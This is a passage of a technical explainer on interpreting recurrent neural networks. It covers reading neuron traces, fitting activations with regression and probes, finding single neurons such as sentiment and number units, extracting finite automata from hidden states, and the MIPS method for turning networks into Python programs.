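| Oscillator | Keeps cycling through the silence | May shift the timing of the cycle |

A trace that fits none of these rows, or fits several, is a mixture, and separating its parts requires finding a combination of neurons that does so. A single pulse cannot distinguish a latch from a counter, because both move once and stay. The long silence tests whether they stay, since either may leak back towards its resting value too slowly to notice in a short run.

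The labels depend on the inputs, as the parity network shows. Starting from (0, 0), it responds to three input sequences as follows.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | p = h1 − 2h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 |

After a single pulse, neuron 1 looks like a latch and neuron 2 looks unused. When every input is 1, both neurons oscillate, and neuron 2 is neuron 1 shifted down by one. Anyone who relied on either test alone would discard neuron 2, but the network cannot track parity without it. Only the run with two separate pulses shows that neuron 2 is neither constant nor a shifted copy of neuron 1. A trace should therefore be discarded only if it is redundant across all the test inputs together.

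### A four-step counter held by two traces

Primozic's mode-switching network receives a change-mode bit and two operands at each step. It must apply one of four logic gates to the operands. XOR is on when exactly one operand is on, AND when both are, NOR when neither is, and NAND unless both are. Whenever the change-mode bit is on, the network should move to the next gate in that order, returning to XOR after NAND. It therefore has to store which gate it is using.

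Primozic found two state neurons that cycle through low (L), zero (Z), high (H) and zero. They are inverted copies of each other, so we can ignore one. Two others cycle through high, high, low and low. All four advance only when the change-mode input is on. The run below begins with the three-level trace at L and the two-level trace at H.

| Change-mode input | Three-level trace | Two-level trace | Pair |
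|---|---|---|---|
| start | L | H | LH |
| on | Z | H | ZH |
| off | Z | H | ZH |
| on | H | L | HL |
| on | Z | L | ZL |
| on | L | H | LH |

Neither trace alone is enough to track the gate. The three-level trace is at zero for two of the four gates, followed by high in one case and low in the other. The two-level trace has the same value for two gates in a row. But the pairs LH, ZH, HL and ZL are all different, and each leads to the next, so together the two traces form a four-step counter. If the two-level trace instead alternated high, low, high, low, it would be low at both zeros of the three-level trace, and the network could not distinguish those two gates.

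The display also suggests an update rule. When the three-level trace is low or high, the next change-mode input sets it to zero and leaves the two-level trace unchanged. When the three-level trace is at zero, the next change-mode input sets it to the current value of the two-level trace, then flips the two-level trace. This rule reproduces the whole cycle, but the weights might produce it in another way. Primozic describes some intermediate signals in this part of the graph that the rule leaves out.

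He could not explain how the network combines the gate with the operands to produce its output. That part of the graph contains chains of logical functions with many inputs, including two neurons with six inputs each, some of them redundant. The traces he identified show what the network stores, but the unexplained part uses that memory within a single step, so plotting activity over time is less helpful there.

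A complete table would suit this part better. The correct output depends on the gate (one of four), the change-mode bit and the two operands, so there are 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 cases. One could run all 32 and record every neuron. All four gates depend only on how many operands are on, so that number is an obvious variable to look for first.

### Fitting activations to candidate variables

Reading traces by eye becomes impractical with hundreds of neurons or thousands of runs. The numerical version is to write down candidate variables, calculate their values at every step, and use regression to see how well they account for the activations. Regression finds the weighted sum of the candidates, plus a constant, that comes closest to a neuron's activation. The usual score is

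R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A score of 0 means the fit is no better than always guessing the average. A probe works in the other direction and predicts a candidate variable from the whole hidden vector.

Both directions are useful in the parity network. Suppose it reads a long random string with zeros and ones equally common. Regressing neuron 1 on the latest input gives an R² of 0.5, and so does regressing it on the previous parity. Regressing it on both gives 1, because neuron 1 adds the input to the previous parity. A linear probe for the new parity has an R² of 0 using neuron 1 alone, about 0.33 using neuron 2 alone, and 1 using both, since p = h1 − 2h2. Searching for the single neuron that best matches parity would therefore miss that the network stores it across both neurons.

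Regression can also help distinguish between two accounts of a network's algorithm. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, trained networks to read sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and give the answer. They analysed a 15-neuron gated recurrent unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM with fewer gates. One possible method, the recursive one, works out each bracket separately and sets unfinished results aside, so after reading the 3 it holds 2 − 3 = −1. The cumulative method keeps a running total of the whole expression, so at the same point it holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. It also has to keep track of whether to add or subtract the next number.

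Hupkes and colleagues first plotted neuron activity beside the symbols, much as a logic analyser would. Two neurons changed sharply whenever the cumulative method would switch from adding to subtracting, but one of them had hardly any weight in the readout. The plots could not show whether the network was calculating a variable for whether to add or subtract. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the values that each method should hold at every step. On 5,000 expressions of nine numbers each, the predicted and true values had a correlation of 0.95 for the cumulative method and 0.52 for the recursive one.

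This is good evidence against the recursive method, but the cumulative method doesn't fit perfectly either. Its total often stays constant for several symbols, whereas the probe's prediction drifted at every step. The probe also did poorly on expressions whose closing brackets all come at the end, which should be easy for the cumulative method because they never require it to return to an earlier plus or minus. The researchers concluded that the network only roughly approximates this method. They could see the mismatch by plotting the predictions over time, but not from the correlation of 0.95.

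A high R² for a linear probe meets only the reading requirement, the first of the four for a state variable, and only for the inputs tested. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, to be tested with other methods. More powerful probes make the problem worse, because they may calculate the variable themselves from information that the network never combines.

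Even as a measure of fit, R² can be misleadingly high. For a counter whose values from 0 to 50 are equally common, an R² of 0.99 still allows a typical error of about 1.5, which is too large to distinguish balanced brackets from one open bracket. R² can also be high because two variables share a trend. In random strings of 100 zeros and ones, the number of steps so far predicts the number of ones so far with an R² of about 0.94, so a neuron that only counts steps would look like a good counter of ones. A long run of zeros distinguishes the two, because only the step counter keeps changing.

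Slowly changing signals can match well by chance even when they have no common trend. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, examined evidence that some neurons encode the reward an animal expects from each action. They simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted randomly and were unrelated to the task. A standard regression test classified 42% of them as encoding expected reward, although its nominal error rate was under 10%. The test treats every trial as independent evidence, but when firing rate and expected reward both drift slowly, a chance match on one trial tends to continue on the next. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, a reply, accepts that such slow changes make a genuine relationship hard to demonstrate.

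Trained networks with long memories raise the same concern. A simple check is to pair the activations from one run with the variable's values from a different run. If the fit is about as good, the original R² is little evidence that the neuron tracks the variable. Further tests are needed to separate the variable from others that fit the correct run equally well.

### Single neurons in networks trained on text

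Much of the interest in individual traces began with *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, in which Andrej Karpathy, Justin Johnson and Li Fei-Fei trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. An LSTM keeps a memory value, called a cell, for each neuron. At every step it multiplies the old value by a forget gate between 0 and 1, then adds new content scaled by an input gate. The researchers coloured each character according to one cell's value. Besides the cells that tracked line length and quotation marks, they found some that switched on inside comments and one that grew stronger with deeper indentation. One quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters. A cell needs a forget gate close to 1 to hold a value for that long, and some forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time.

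Later researchers searched for such cells more systematically. *LSTMVis* (2016) describes a tool for finding hidden units that stay on throughout a stretch of text selected by the user, and other places where the same units are on. In a test with nested brackets, several units were on at the deepest level, so the network did not dedicate a single neuron to it. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) plotted the cells of LSTMs that had learned to check six kinds of bracket, each balanced independently of the others. The traces looked like a set of counters running in parallel. When a network had to match two kinds of bracket in the correct nested order, its traces suggested a complicated counting scheme that did not work.

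Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described the best-known single neuron in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a 4,096-neuron variant of the LSTM to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One neuron tracked whether a review was favourable. Applying a threshold to its final value classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 neurons. Fixing the neuron's value while the network generated reviews generally made them favourable if the value was positive and unfavourable if it was negative. Radford and colleagues took the small difference in accuracy to mean that this neuron held almost all the information the network stored about sentiment.

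The difference in accuracy doesn't support that conclusion, because other neurons may hold the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, retrained the classifier without the sentiment neuron, and its accuracy on a set of short film reviews changed from 91.76% to 91.87%. A classifier using only that neuron reached 88.52%, and one using 100 randomly chosen neurons usually did better. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every review cut the full classifier's accuracy to 52.17%, so the final cell values, which had seemed to summarise the whole review, depended heavily on the last word.

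These results are compatible with the neuron's effect on generated text. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier but left the language model intact, so they showed that sentiment could be read from other neurons, but didn't show that the model ignored this one. It is also unsurprising that 100 random neurons together hold more information than one good one. The neuron is a convenient place to read and change sentiment, but the network also stores sentiment elsewhere.

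Other work suggests neurons differ greatly in how specialised they are. *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (2019) found that removing an arbitrary neuron from an LSTM classifier had little effect on overall accuracy, while removing neurons specialised for one label made the network noticeably worse at that label. Sharkey and colleagues point out that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a label based on a few clear examples may describe only part of what a neuron does. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) found that in language models, learned features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, were easier to interpret than individual neurons.

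*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) shows that researchers can learn a lot from traces when they choose the inputs carefully and combine several methods. The researchers studied how an LSTM with two layers of 650 neurons makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the network has to remember that "boy" is singular even though "cars" is plural. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns and averaged the traces word by word.

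Two neurons stood out, one for singular subjects and one for plural. Their input gates opened at the subject and then mostly closed, while their forget gates stayed close to 1 until the verb. Removing the singular neuron reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2% on sentences with a singular subject followed by a plural noun. Removing it had no comparable effect on a collection of natural sentences, so the researchers might have overlooked it without purpose-built sentences.

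They also trained a probe on the activity of all the other neurons when the subject appeared. The probe correctly identified the subject as singular or plural for a few words, but gave the opposite answer once a noun with the other number appeared. These neurons encoded the number of the latest noun, so the network stored grammatical number in two ways that lasted for different lengths of time.

To find out what controlled the gates, Lakretz and colleagues looked for neurons that tracked the grammatical structure of the sentence. They used regression to predict how many phrases were still open at each word. This number usually rises with the word's position, so they chose sentences in which the two were unrelated. The regression reached an R² of 0.85 and gave high weights to a small group of neurons. The activity of one of these neurons rose between the subject and its verb, even when another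 clause separated them, and then dropped abruptly.

The weights helped explain this neuron's role. It had unusually positive connections to the forget gates of the singular and plural neurons and unusually negative connections to their input gates. While active, it therefore tends to preserve both neurons' stored values and block input from new nouns. The traces of other neurons in the group were not easy to interpret, although removing the whole group made agreement errors more common.

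## Grouping hidden vectors into discrete states and extracting a program

Lakretz and colleagues could explain only a small minority of the 1,300 neurons in their network. Grouping whole hidden vectors is one way to avoid labelling neurons one at a time. If a network's memory takes only a few distinct values, the vectors that store the same value can form a group, and the groups can serve as the states of a finite automaton. The MIPS system goes further and turns what it finds into a short Python program.

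### From hidden vectors to an automaton

Most methods use some version of the following steps.

1. Run the network on many strings and record the hidden vector after every symbol.
2. Sort the vectors into groups.
3. For each group and each input symbol, find the group that the network moves to next. If vectors in one group lead to different groups, choose the most common destination. Choose each group's output in the same way.
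4. Minimise the automaton by merging equivalent states.
5. Compare the automaton with the network on new strings.

The fourth step rests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) explains. Two strings are equivalent if appending the same symbols to both always gives the same output. A finite automaton can do the task exactly when the strings fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest such automaton has one state for each class, so it is unique apart from the names of its states. One can find it by grouping the states by output, then repeatedly splitting any group whose members go to different groups on the same input, until no group needs splitting.

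The last step should compare the automaton with the network's answers, even where those are wrong, because an accurate automaton makes the same mistakes as the network.

### When nearby vectors are in different states

The parity network visits three hidden vectors: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The first and last are equivalent states, since the count of ones is even at both, but they are the farthest apart, at a distance of √5, or about 2.24. The vector (1, 0) is 1 away from (0, 0) and about 1.41 from (2, 1). A method that sorts nearby vectors into two groups will therefore put (0, 0) and (1, 0) together, mixing an even state with an odd one.

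(1, 0) occurs twice as often as (0, 0) on random strings, so it determines the majority votes for the mixed group. The resulting automaton is as follows.

| Group | Output | Next group on 0 | Next group on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | A | B |
| B: (2, 1) | 0 | A | A |

This automaton starts in A. It gives the wrong answer on both strings of length one, and on long random strings it is right half the time, no better than guessing. Minimising the automaton doesn't fix this, because A and B have different outputs and the original mistake is inside A.

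Now suppose that each vector has its own group.

| Group | Output | Next group on 0 | Next group on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (2, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Minimisation first puts (0, 0) and (2, 1) together because both output 0. They also move to equivalent states on each input, so they stay together, and the result is the correct two-state automaton. The mistake was to ask for two clusters because the task needs two states. It is safer to start with too many clusters, because minimisation can merge clusters but cannot separate vectors that were wrongly put in the same one.

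### Grids and clusters

Giles and colleagues introduced a way to extract automata from groups of hidden vectors in the early 1990s. In 1996 Omlin and Giles described a version that divides each neuron's range into equal intervals, splitting the space of hidden vectors into a grid of cells. Starting from the initial vector, the method applies every input symbol, records which cell the network reaches, and continues from each new cell. The first vector found in a cell represents the whole cell.

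The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Omlin and Giles used networks with 8 hidden neurons. With 50 neurons, even two intervals per neuron give 2⁵⁰ cells, about a million billion. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this partitioning on networks of that size and larger. After 1,000 seconds the automata were still incomplete, often with more than 60,000 states, and they covered almost no strings of 1,000 symbols. They were usually over 99% accurate on the strings they covered, but perhaps only because nearly every vector was in its own cell.

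Other researchers used k-means clustering, which groups the vectors into k clusters by placing k centres so that the vectors are as close as possible to their nearest centre. The clusters follow the data instead of a fixed grid, but the user has to choose k without knowing how many states the network has.

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested whether such clusters match real states. They trained networks on 59 tasks with known minimal automata and kept the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate. A clustering counted as perfect if no cluster contained vectors from two different states of the true automaton. K-means did well only when k was several times the true number of states. With eight times as many clusters as states, its clustering was perfect for 58% of the networks. Automata built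 from perfect clusterings had too many states, but minimisation reduced them to the true automata.

The researchers give one reason to expect extra clusters. In a standard way of building an automaton into a network by hand, the hidden vector records the last transition, so each combination of state and input symbol has its own cluster. Similarly, the parity network's two vectors for the even state differ in whether the last symbol was a 0 or a 1.

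A method can also get a perfect score by hardly grouping the vectors at all, so the number of clusters matters as much as their purity. Mean shift, an algorithm that finds regions where vectors are dense, scored perfectly on 1,331 of the networks at its finest setting. But it sometimes produced 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 vectors, and a cluster with only one vector is always pure.

Clustering worked best on GRUs and worst on simple ReLU networks, perhaps because ReLU activations have no upper limit. Muškardin and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on vectors labelled with their true states, and it separated the states perfectly in 91% of the networks. Most of the networks therefore stored the state in a linearly separable form, including many where k-means failed to find it. However, training such a classifier requires knowing the states beforehand.

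### Learning the automaton by querying the network

Weiss and colleagues instead used the network's answers to decide which vectors to separate. They started with L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an unknown automaton from a "teacher" that answers two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner submits a string and the teacher returns the correct output. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a counterexample, a string on which the automaton is wrong.

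L* uses the trained network as its teacher. On the parity network, it starts with the empty string and the strings 0 and 1, for which the network outputs 0, 0 and 1. The string 1 has a different output from the empty string, so it must lead to a different state. L* then extends it, and the network outputs 1 for 10 and 0 for 11. Every extension now matches a known state, so L* proposes a two-state automaton, which is correct. This took only five strings and no hidden vectors. In larger automata, two states may have the same output but produce different outputs after more symbols, so L* also compares the outputs when various endings are added to the strings.

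Membership queries are easy because one only has to run the network. Equivalence queries are hard because no number of test strings can show that the two agree on all strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore use the hidden vectors to search for disagreements. They divide the space of vectors into regions, starting with just one, and treat the regions as the states of a second, rough automaton. The method explores both automata side by side on the same strings. Sometimes a single region corresponds to two different states of the L* automaton. Since those states differ, some ending should distinguish them, and the method runs the network on strings with that ending. There are two possible results:

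- If the network contradicts the L* automaton, the string is a counterexample, and L* revises its automaton.
- If the network agrees with the L* automaton, the region contains vectors that the network treats differently, and the method splits it.

Each split adds one region, except for the first, which makes many so that the search doesn't end too early. This avoids having to choose the number of groups in advance. The method also never splits a region because of distance alone. In the parity network, it would separate (0, 0) from (1, 0) because their outputs differ, however close they are.

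The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds from each of seven GRUs trained on the Tomita languages, a standard set of small tasks. It also found mistakes in an LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained to recognise simple email addresses, even though the LSTM scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, while random testing found no errors in 400 seconds.

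A GRU trained on balanced brackets also classified all of its about 44,600 training strings correctly. Each early counterexample led L* to an automaton that could handle one more level of nesting. Eventually, the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. High test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the variable its task seems to require, such as a count of open brackets.

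Every state of an L* automaton reflects a difference that the method observed in the network's outputs. But the search for counterexamples can stop too early, and in one case the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. With networks that haven't learned a simple rule, it is more common for the automaton to keep growing until time runs out. For the email network, L* reached 134 states, and the automaton's accuracy was close to random even on the training strings. The extraction exposed errors but didn't explain what the network stored.

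L* produces an automaton that describes the network's behavior. If the automaton is minimal and matches the network on every string, the hidden vector must determine the automaton's state, because the vector fixes all future outputs and any two states of a minimal automaton differ in some future output. The state can therefore be computed from the vector in principle, although the calculation might be complicated and the state might not correspond to any direction or cluster.

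### Merging a prefix tree

*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) uses a fixed set of strings and needs no equivalence queries. The method starts with a prefix tree, an automaton with one state for each distinct prefix of the strings. For example, the strings "ab" and "aa" give states for the empty string, "a", "ab" and "aa". Each state stores the network's output and hidden vector after that prefix. The tree reproduces the network's answers on the strings in the set but cannot handle new ones.

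The method then merges two states if they meet both of these conditions:

- The network gives the same output at both.
- The cosine similarity of their hidden vectors is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is usually 0.01.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction. Merging creates loops in the tree, which let the automaton process strings of any length. Finally, the method minimises the automaton.

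The value of κ makes sense for tanh networks whose neurons are nearly always close to −1 or 1. If two vectors of 100 such neurons differ in just one neuron, their cosine similarity is about 0.98. A threshold of 0.99 therefore merges two vectors only if every neuron has the same sign in both. The same rule suits ReLU networks less well. In the parity network, the vector (0, 0) has no direction, so its cosine similarity to any vector is undefined. One would have to merge identical vectors by a separate rule and leave the remaining merges to minimisation.

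Merrill and Tsilivis tested the method on the Tomita languages, which Masaru Tomita defined in 1982. For each language, a network has to decide whether a string of a's and b's belongs to it.

| Language | Strings that belong | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only a's | 1 |
| 2 | "ab" repeated any number of times | 2 |
| 3 | No odd run of a's followed by an odd run of b's | 4 |
| 4 | No "aaa" anywhere | 3 |
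| 5 | Even number of a's and even number of b's | 4 |
| 6 | Numbers of a's and b's differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | b's, then a's, then b's, then a's, any of which may be missing | 4 |

These counts leave out the rejecting state that the automaton enters once no continuation could put the string in the language. With 300 strings in the prefix tree, the method found the correct automaton for the first six languages in every run. For the seventh, it averaged 99.62% accuracy and found the exact automaton in three of five runs. K-means with 20 clusters matched it on the first six languages but scored 57.35% on the seventh, close to chance.

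The threshold can still cause errors. On the second language, a loose setting of κ = 0.5 merged too many states and produced an automaton that accepted only the empty string. A strict setting gave a correct automaton with many redundant states, and minimisation reduced it to two states. As with clustering, it is better to merge too little, since minimisation can remove redundant states afterwards.

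Merrill and Tsilivis also found that training a network for longer makes extraction easier, even after the network has stopped making mistakes. Their networks reached 100% accuracy within one or two passes through the training data. For the sixth language, extracting the correct automaton from the network took far fewer strings after 20 passes than after 2. For the first six languages, the number of states before minimisation also tended to fall as training continued. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that the weights keep growing and push the neurons towards −1 and 1, so that vectors for the same state become more alike. Van Rossem and Saxe directly study how such vectors merge during training.

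### Noise that makes clusters form

Training can also be designed to push vectors into clusters. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added random noise to the input of each tanh neuron during training. The noise changes a neuron's output a lot when its total input is near zero, where tanh is steep, but has little effect when the output is close to −1 or 1, where the curve is almost flat. The network therefore learns to keep its neurons' outputs near −1 or 1 when it has to store information reliably.

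The researchers also penalised large weights, which tends to switch unneeded neurons off. To keep the noise from turning them back on, they multiplied each neuron's noise by its previous activation, so a neuron at zero receives none. In a 20-neuron network trained on the third Tomita language, only four neurons stayed active. Their activations formed eight compact clusters, which minimisation reduced to the correct automaton.

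These clusters behaved like real states when the network ran. For each task, 20 networks kept 100% accuracy on strings of a million symbols, although they were trained on strings of at most 100. An ordinary LSTM began to fail on the third Tomita language after about 300,000 symbols. When Oliva and Lago-Fernández pushed the hidden vectors away from the clusters, the vectors returned to the expected clusters within a few steps. Because small errors die out instead of building up, an automaton can describe such a network over very long runs.

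Another of their networks added numbers in base 4, reading one digit of each number at a time. It had six active neurons and 14 clusters, but only one neuron had connections back into the recurrent layer. That neuron presumably stores the carry, the only information that addition needs to pass from one digit to the next. The other five affect only the current output. Counting clusters alone would suggest a much larger memory than the single on/off value found by inspecting the weights.

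### Numeric inputs and written outputs

All these automata read inputs from a small, fixed set of symbols. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended state merging to inputs that can be any number. Each arrow in their automaton has an interval, such as 0 to 10, and the automaton follows the arrow if the input is inside that interval. They turned the Tomita languages into numeric tasks by replacing one letter with numbers from 0 to 10 and the other with numbers from −10 to 0. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on every test string and had the same number of states as those for the original languages.

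The user must choose in advance which ranges of numbers to distinguish. If a range is too broad, two sequences with the same representation in the automaton may produce different network outputs, and the method cannot represent the network faithfully. The numeric Tomita tasks are an easy test because they depend almost entirely on two ranges. A network that responds gradually to its input would be harder to represent.

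Another extension extracts finite-state transducers, which are automata that write output as they read. A transducer can, for example, turn "run" with tags for third person singular into "runs". In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) extracted transducers from simple recurrent networks trained on real language data. They clustered the hidden vectors with k-means, then split any cluster in which the same input symbol often led to different outputs or destinations, an idea they took from Weiss and colleagues.

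The method worked best on word endings and other inflections. For Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, it reached 86.5% accuracy on new words, the same as a transducer that experts had written by hand. For Tagalog it reached only 38.3%, while the experts' transducer reached 77.8%. The automatic transducer for Cebuano had 280 states and the experts' had 30. Ginn and colleagues had already minimised the automatic one, so each of its states behaves differently from the others on at least some input. But minimisation merges only states that behave identically, so one rare error in the network can keep two states separate that a person would treat as the same.

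Predicting pronunciation was much harder, with accuracies from 5.7% for Korean to 59.8% for Romanian. The "c" in "cat" sounds different from the "c" in "cent", and the network had to choose the sound before reading the next letter. No grouping of its hidden vectors could fix this because they don't yet contain information about that letter.

### MIPS: from a trained network to Python

An automaton with hundreds of states may be accurate without explaining much. For example, a counter that runs from 0 to 100 needs 101 states as an automaton but only one line of code as a program. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a method for finding such programs automatically. MIPS trains a recurrent network on examples of a task, simplifies it, works out which numbers or bits its hidden vectors represent,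 and searches for formulas that update them.

It starts by looking for the smallest network that can do the task. The networks have the form

h' = f(h, x), y = g(h')

where f and g are small feedforward ReLU networks with a linear last layer. Five numbers describe the design: the length of the hidden vector, and the width and depth of f and of g. MIPS ranks about 75 million combinations from simple to complex and tries larger designs until one of five training runs is perfect on the test data. It then searches downwards for a simpler design that also works.

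A small hidden vector leaves less room for redundant states. Parity, for example, needs only one number in this type of network, because f can update the parity value p within its layers, using the rule derived earlier for the parity network. The hidden vector is then p, which has one value for even and one for odd. Sixteen of the 62 tasks that Michaud and colleagues tried needed only one hidden number. For tasks that repeat the input from k steps earlier, the search produced hidden vectors of k + 1 numbers, enough to store the current input and the previous k.

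The trained weights still look random because many different sets of weights give the same behavior. MIPS applies five "normalisers" in a fixed order to put the trained weights in a simpler form.

| Normaliser | Effect |
|---|---|
| Whitening | Rescales the hidden vectors so they vary equally in every direction, which makes the next step more accurate |
| Jordan normal form | Changes the basis so that the hidden variables affect each other as little as possible |
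| Toeplitz | Uses the remaining freedom to simplify the input weights |
| De-bias | Moves constants that don't affect later steps out of the update and into the output |
| Quantisation | Rounds weights within 0.01 of a whole number |

The second normaliser has to allow for delay lines, in which one variable passes its value to another. A delay line cannot be separated into independent variables, but trained weights only approximate one, so an exact calculation can wrongly separate it. Suppose h1' = h2 and h2' = 0.01 h1, ignoring the input. This is nearly a delay line, but exact calculation separates it into two variables that each shrink to a tenth of their size at every step, one of them also changing sign. MIPS keeps the delay line by using a wide tolerance that treats the small weight as zero when choosing a basis.

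On the task of adding the last five numbers, the programs extracted with and without normalisers are both correct, but only the one with normalisers shows how the task is done. Its five variables store the last five inputs in order, and its output is a + b + c + d + e. Without normalisers, the five variables have starting values such as 198 and 483, the updates include a' = −b + c + 190, and the output is 483 − d.

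### Turning hidden vectors into integers and bits

To write a program, MIPS has to replace approximate hidden values with exact ones. Suppose that a one-number hidden vector takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbouring values are 1.5, 3 and 1.5, and their greatest common divisor is 1.5. The values are therefore

1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2

and the network may be storing the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The method works even though 3 never appears. The starting point is arbitrary, since 0, 1, 3 and 4 with an offset of 1.7 would fit just as well.

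Noise makes this harder. If one gap were 3.01 instead of 3, the exact common divisor of 1.5 and that gap would fall from 1.5 to a useless 0.01. MIPS therefore ignores remainders below a tolerance. It tries many tolerances and keeps the one that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the size of the integers and the remaining errors. For longer hidden vectors, it finds a regular lattice of points, which may be slanted and stretched, by applying the same idea to the areas or volumes between points.

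Other networks store bits. With b bits there are 2ᵇ clusters, and MIPS tries every way of matching the clusters to bit strings and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four, so this search is practical only for a few bits.

Once every hidden vector has a label, f and g become tables of inputs and outputs, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce them. For bits, it writes a general logical formula. If the order of the bits doesn't matter, it also tries a formula based on how many of them are on, and keeps the shorter of the two. For integers, it first tries a weighted sum with whole-number weights. If that fails, it tests every formula of up to six symbols, using operations such as addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value.

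For binary addition with input bits c and d, the resulting program updates two bits:

a' = b XOR c XOR d

b' = 1 if b + c + d > 1, and 0 otherwise

The output is a and the carry is b. This is the addition method taught at school. Neither update uses the old value of a, so b is the only state variable, although the hidden vectors form four clusters. Michaud and colleagues used a formal verification tool to prove that this program adds binary numbers of any length correctly. The proof applies to the network only if its hidden vectors stay close enough to the four clusters on longer inputs.

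### What MIPS solved and where it failed

MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of the 62 tasks. The benchmark included only tasks that a recurrent network could learn perfectly, so the 30 failures came from extraction rather than training. Michaud and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Turbo two example lists per task and three attempts to write a program. It solved 30 tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that it did not. This comparison dates from January 2024 and is weak evidence about current language models, which are much more capable.

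MIPS solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. It found the parity of the last two or three bits but not of the last four. Storing the last four bits takes 16 clusters, so the enormous number of possible labels may partly explain that failure.

Michaud and colleagues identify two main reasons why MIPS fails. In some networks, the hidden vectors almost form a lattice, but noise or curvature gives a few of them the wrong integer. A person could probably still guess the formula from the table, but MIPS requires an exact match. In other networks, the state variable is continuous, so no set of integers or bits describes it. The networks that output the most common number so far, for example, seem to store continuous quantities. Michaud and colleagues think MIPS came close to succeeding in many of the failed cases and that better training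 and lattice finding would help.

MIPS trains the networks it explains and selects them for being small, so even its successful results have the same limitation as Primozic's bonsai networks.

### Different programs for the same behavior

The later *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) handles continuous values by using a transformer in which each part either copies a number from another position or does a small calculation on two numbers. A program that searches for formulas can describe each part separately. The system matched MIPS on most shared tasks, although it did slightly worse on binary addition. It also closely fitted five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average. The transformer has no hidden vector to carry information forward, so tasks that need memory over long sequences may require more layers as the sequence grows.

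One of the shared tasks simulates a weight on a spring. The task's definition uses two state variables, position and velocity. Each input is a force, the velocity changes by the force minus the position, and the position changes by the new velocity. The program that Zhang and colleagues extracted stores no velocity. Writing y for the position and x for the input, with subscripts for time steps, it computes

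yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

This gives the same positions because the velocity is just the difference between the last two positions. When the researchers blocked access to those two positions and trained the model again, it found another rule:

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second, so they describe the same motion, but they require the system to store different variables. A program that gives correct outputs can therefore have different variables from the network it is meant to explain. To show that a network stores velocity, for example, we have to find velocity in its hidden vector and check how the network uses it.

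## When extracted discrete states are an artefact

Grouping hidden vectors produces an automaton even when the network has no discrete states. The apparent states may come from the choice of groups, how even an untrained network responds to input, or noise. Researchers argued about these possibilities in the 1990s, and later experiments have found both real and misleading states.

### Nearby vectors that come apart

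Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that extraction methods cannot safely group nearby hidden vectors into one state, because nearby vectors need not be equivalent.

Kolen's example is a network of three tanh neurons with no input. It outputs A when the first neuron is negative and B otherwise. He started 1,000 copies from hidden vectors inside a ball of radius 0.01 and let them run.

| Step | The 1,000 hidden vectors | Outputs |
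|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inside the ball | All A |
| 1 | Stretched in one direction | All B |
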